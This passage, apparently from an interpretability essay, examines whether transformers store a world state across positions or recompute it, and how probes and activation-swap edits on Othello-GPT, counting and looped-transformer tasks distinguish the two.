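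Othello-GPT's relative labels happen to protect against this problem. An unflipped disc switches between "mine" and "yours" at every move, so a leftover record from the previous move would be wrong about nearly every disc except those just flipped. The linear probes could not reach 99.6% accuracy by reading such a record.

Tang and colleagues scored their box probes only on the objects that the story mentioned, for a similar reason. A box held at most three of 100 possible objects, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would have been right at least 97% of the time if scored on all 100.

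Recent tokens can also supply the information that a stored state would carry. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process that moves at random between four hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Linear probes explained 92.5% of the variance in these probabilities when the symbols were informative and 84.9% when they were less so.

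Probes on an untrained transformer were about as accurate as probes on the trained one, and probes that read only a list of the last four symbols matched or beat both. In the less informative case, the probes' average divergence from the correct probabilities was 0.0246 for the trained network, 0.0247 for the untrained one and 0.0114 for the list. Almost every position has four symbols before it, so a probe that reads out recent symbols should transfer between positions whatever the network stores. A control that reads only the recent tokens would detect this kind of transfer.

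### One format without any storage

The weakest step is the last one, from a shared direction to storage. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, in parallel. An attention head that runs at position $t$ adds

$$z(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W x(s)$$

to the residual stream, where $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the share of its attention that goes to position $s$, and $W$ is a matrix that is the same for every $s$ and $t$. In Sudoku, "there is a 9 in row 3" is true if any earlier token put a 9 in that row. A head could check this at every position by attending to such tokens, with $W$ turning each of them into the same vector $u$. It would then add $u$ after 30 placements and again after 50.

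A frozen probe would transfer perfectly between those two positions even though the network had computed the fact twice and passed no information from one record to the other. Erasing the record at placement 30 would leave the record at placement 50 intact. This kind of recomputation would produce the high AUC along the Sudoku solution.

If a model uses one procedure to compute the state at every position, the state will probably have a common format, so finding a common format is weak evidence that the model stores the state. Shared weights don't guarantee a common format, though. Othello-GPT uses the same weights at every move, but its code for the board changes sign because the computation depends on whose turn it is.

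A recurrent network passes only its hidden state to the next step, so it can't access earlier tokens. If a probe can read the key's location from the hidden state at the token "plant", and the words "Ana waters the plant" don't reveal it, the hidden state must have carried that location forward from "shelf". In a recurrent network, then, even a local probe's success shows that the location was stored.

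A frozen probe's success also shows that the stored code has kept its direction. Using the same weights at every step doesn't make this likely in a recurrent network, because a memory $n$ steps old has been through the update $n$ times. In a linear network with hidden state $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input, a code $u$ becomes $A^n u$. It keeps its direction only if $A u = \lambda u$ for some number $\lambda > 0$, and its strength only if $\lambda = 1$. Lei and colleagues found rotating codes, which show that trained networks often don't meet the first condition.

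### How far a transformer can carry a state

The number of layers in a transformer also limits how many times it can pass a state from one position to another. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes looking up past tokens, which attention does well, from maintaining a state through successive updates. Attention reads the vectors entering a layer and adds to those leaving it, so a state that depends on the previous position's state has to be at least one layer higher. If a state first appears after layer 4, it can move between positions at most twice by the end of layer 6, although each move can cover any distance.

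*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) proves that if a network can produce the state at each position only from the state at the previous position, it needs at least $t$ layers to reach the state after $t$ steps. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network has to take in many moves at once. The board that a probe reads after move 40, for example, can't be the result of 40 successive updates.

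A model can also track state in a way that falls between passing it along and computing it from scratch. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. Rearrangements can be combined in groups, so the first layer can combine neighbouring pairs, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and so on. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100, since $2^7 = 128$.

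To find out which method the models used, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the answer. They then restored the original activations for every token up to some position, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer returned. The results fitted the grouping method and showed no sign of step-by-step updating. Some models also used a shortcut that first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even.

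With the grouping method, the network passes partial results between positions but not the current order of the objects, so a frozen probe can fail even though later positions use what earlier ones computed. After layer 5, the vector at the 20th rearrangement contains the current order, because the last 32 rearrangements include the whole sequence so far. At the 60th, the vector after the same layer contains only the combined effect of the last 32 rearrangements, so both frozen and local probes for the current order should fail.

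Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training gives transformers little reason to compress the past into each vector, because attention can look up any earlier token when it becomes relevant. They add a training objective in which a small extra network predicts the vector at the next position from the current vector and the next token. If training meets this objective and the usual one perfectly, each vector contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future.

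Even then, the transformer computes each vector by attending to the earlier tokens, and it no longer needs the extra network after training. The vectors follow a consistent update rule, as they would in a recurrent network, but the transformer doesn't have to compute one from another. Predicting the next vector from the last one therefore doesn't prove that the transformer stores the state either.

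### Why a common format can matter anyway

The best argument for caring about a common format also comes from the equation for the attention head, where the matrix $W$ is the same for every position $s$ that the head reads from. If the network writes the key's place along $u$ at "shelf", at "plant" and at every full stop, a later head can read it from any of them with one set of weights. If each position used an unrelated direction, a head that read the key's place at "shelf" could not read it at "plant". So even if the network recomputes the state each time, a common format lets the same later components use every copy.

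Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same stack of layers repeatedly and can make more passes on longer problems. Their models started from one entity and followed a chain of relations to others. In one of the two designs, the vector at the answer position held the current entity, and at each pass attention selected the next relation to apply. After the model used a relation, the vector of that relation's token changed, so each relation had a "live" form and a "consumed" form.

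The researchers estimated the difference between the live and consumed forms at relations 5 to 11 and tested it at relation 14, which was beyond the longest training inputs. Replacing the live form with the consumed one reduced the accuracy of that step to 9.4%. Adding the estimated direction brought it back to 93.8%, the same as without any edit, while a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. Attention therefore responds to the same direction at a position that wasn't used to estimate it, although the test used the same chains as the estimate. But this doesn't show storage, because the direction marks the status of each relation separately.

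### Edits that separate storage from recomputation

To find out whether the network stores a state, an experimenter has to change the state in one place and look for the effect in another. For example, the experimenter could change the key's recorded location from "shelf" to "drawer" without changing the text.

| Edit | If later positions read the early record | If each position recomputes the state from the text |
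|---|---|---|
| Change the record at the early position | The decoded state and the outputs at later positions change too | Later positions keep the true state |
| Change the record at the later position only | The output there changes if the network uses the record | The same |
| Change the record at the later position, using the direction learned at the early one | The output there changes if the network uses that direction | The same |

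Only the first edit distinguishes storage from recomputation. The other two show whether the network uses the record at the later position, and whether it uses the direction that transferred. The Othello and Sudoku edits, for example, changed the prediction at the edited position.

Abdullah X's swaps in the hidden-state models have the same limit. Replacing an activation with one from a position in a different hidden state changed the output more than replacing it with one from the same state. The difference was 0.227 when the symbols were informative, 0.072 when they were less so and 0.002 when they were nearly uninformative. These results show how much the output depends on the state at that position, but not how the state got there.

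An edit made after layer 4 can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers. A probe at a later position after layer 4 will therefore read the same state as before, whether or not the network stores the state, so the experimenter has to probe later positions in higher layers.

The result also depends on how much of the vector the edit replaces. Replacing the whole vector at "shelf" in an early layer also replaces the identity of the word. A network that recomputes the key's place from the text would then work from the wrong word, and its later positions would follow the edit as if they had read a stored state. Changing the vector only along the state's direction avoids this, as does taking the replacement from a text with the same word at that position. An edit at one position also misses any copies of the state at other positions, so the experimenter should also try editing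 every position since the state last changed.

Finally, the experimenter should score only pairs of texts in which the edit should change the answer. In other pairs, an unchanged answer would count as a success even if the edit had no effect, which is the same problem that out-of-date labels cause.

### Swapping the latest hidden state

Grant and colleagues used this kind of edit on a counting task. A network receives between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce the same number of response tokens and then stop. An obvious way to solve the task is to keep a running count that rises with each object, falls with each response and ends at zero.

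Grant and colleagues trained recurrent networks and two-layer transformers to more than 99% accuracy. In the transformers, they replaced the whole vector at a response token after the first layer with one from another sequence. Suppose the original sequence had three objects and one response so far, leaving two responses to give, while the other had one object and one response and should stop. After the swap, the network should stop early if the latest vector carries the count, but still give two more responses if later steps recompute it.

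Such a running count could exist only in the output of the first layer, because tokens can't be combined before the first layer's attention, and nothing can pass to another position after the second layer's attention. After the swap, the transformers kept to the original sequence in 96.4% of trials. The figure was 94.9% in a second version of the task, where filler tokens among the objects kept the transformers from using position as a substitute for the count.

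Grant and colleagues searched for a rotation of a recurrent network's hidden state in which some coordinates held only the count, and swapped just those coordinates. Swapping the whole hidden state would tell us little, because everything the network remembers is in that state. In a task with several kinds of object token, GRUs continued from the swapped count in 94.6% of trials and LSTMs in 99.3%.

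The same search in the transformers' vectors after the first layer succeeded in only 11% to 13% of trials. The transformers better fit a description in which each object counts as +1, each response counts as −1, and the network recomputes the sum at every step. Swapping the value of a single token gave the predicted result in 80.0% of trials, and in 93.5% for the transformers trained with filler tokens.

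A failed search for a count is weaker evidence than the full swap, because the search depends on the kind of map the experimenters allow, while the swap doesn't depend on any map. When objects and responses were the same token, the experimenters found the count in GRUs in only 37.0% of trials with the rotation, but in 99.1% with a more flexible linear map.

But the full swap covers only the latest position. A later step could take the count from an earlier response token and correct for the distance, and the swap would not detect this. The transformers were also so shallow that the proof had already ruled out counting step by step. The results are good evidence that small transformers can solve a task that seems to need a running count without carrying one forward, but they provide little evidence about deep transformers.

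### Transformers that do pass the state on

A transformer with enough depth can learn to pass a state along. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on inputs of 32 symbols. Its two-layer block runs 32 times, so it has at least one layer for each step. Each input begins with the rules of a small machine. Each later symbol moves the machine to a new state and makes it emit an output, and the network has to give both the state and the output. The answer for position $k$ first becomes readable after loop $k$.

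Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that had the same rules and the same last 24 symbols but different machine states after the eighth symbol. They copied the vector at position 8 after loop 8 from one run into the other, which should change the later answers in 237 of the 256 pairs. In all 237 pairs, and in each of ten models, the network then gave exactly the states and outputs of the run the vector came from at all 24 later positions. Copying a vector back into its own run changed nothing. A single vector therefore determined the rest of the computation, whereas Grant and colleagues found the opposite in two-layer transformers.

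The network used this state but didn't keep it readable. A single readout, trained with the network, gives the answers after every loop, so it works like a frozen probe across loops. Its accuracy on the early answers fell long before the run ended. Models trained only on the last position's answer got it right 100% of the time after 32 loops but only 22.3% of the time after 64. Models trained instead on one randomly chosen position per example were 99.8% accurate after 64 loops. So a network can carry a state forward even if a frozen readout can't recover it later, and whether the state stays readable depends partly on what training rewards.

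A state may also be readable before later positions can use it. In models that kept their answers well, the experimenters held each position's vector fixed from the loop at which its answer first appeared. Accuracy on the final answer fell from 100% to 4.1%, but fixing the vectors four loops later did not reduce accuracy. Each vector has to keep changing for a few loops before later positions can use a fixed copy of it.

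The second design that Liang and colleagues studied also passes the state along, but less reliably. The entity reached after each relation appears at that relation's position. The researchers replaced the vector at position 5 with one from a chain that had the same relations but started from a different entity. The decoded entity matched the new chain in 90.6% of 64 cases at the next position and in 71.9% at position 14, and the final answer matched in 73.4%. When they edited position 12, which is beyond the longest chains in training, the next entity changed as predicted in only 56% of cases.

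Evidence suggests that pretrained language models gather information late. Tang and colleagues' probes missed most boxes at the last token, and they also failed to find a box's updated contents at the phrase that changed them. An instruction to remove an object seems to leave a mark that suppresses the object's name in answers about any box. These models can answer many questions correctly without keeping a record of the boxes' contents that a frozen probe could read throughout the story.

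A model can also store the state in its own text. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studied transformers that write down the current state after each step. Activation patching showed that each new state depends mainly on the first layer's neurons at the current input token and the late layers' neurons at the last written state. The state persists because the model writes it as a token and reads it again. A frozen probe would transfer well between these written states, but it could do so just by identifying the current token.

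The deciding test for Othello-GPT is a small extension of the published edits. The experimenter would change one disc in the network's record after, say, move 20, add a move that is legal on both boards and leaves that disc alone, and then decode the board after move 21 in a higher layer, allowing for the change of player. If the disc still has the edited colour, the network took it from its earlier record. If the true colour has returned, the network recomputed the board from the list of moves.
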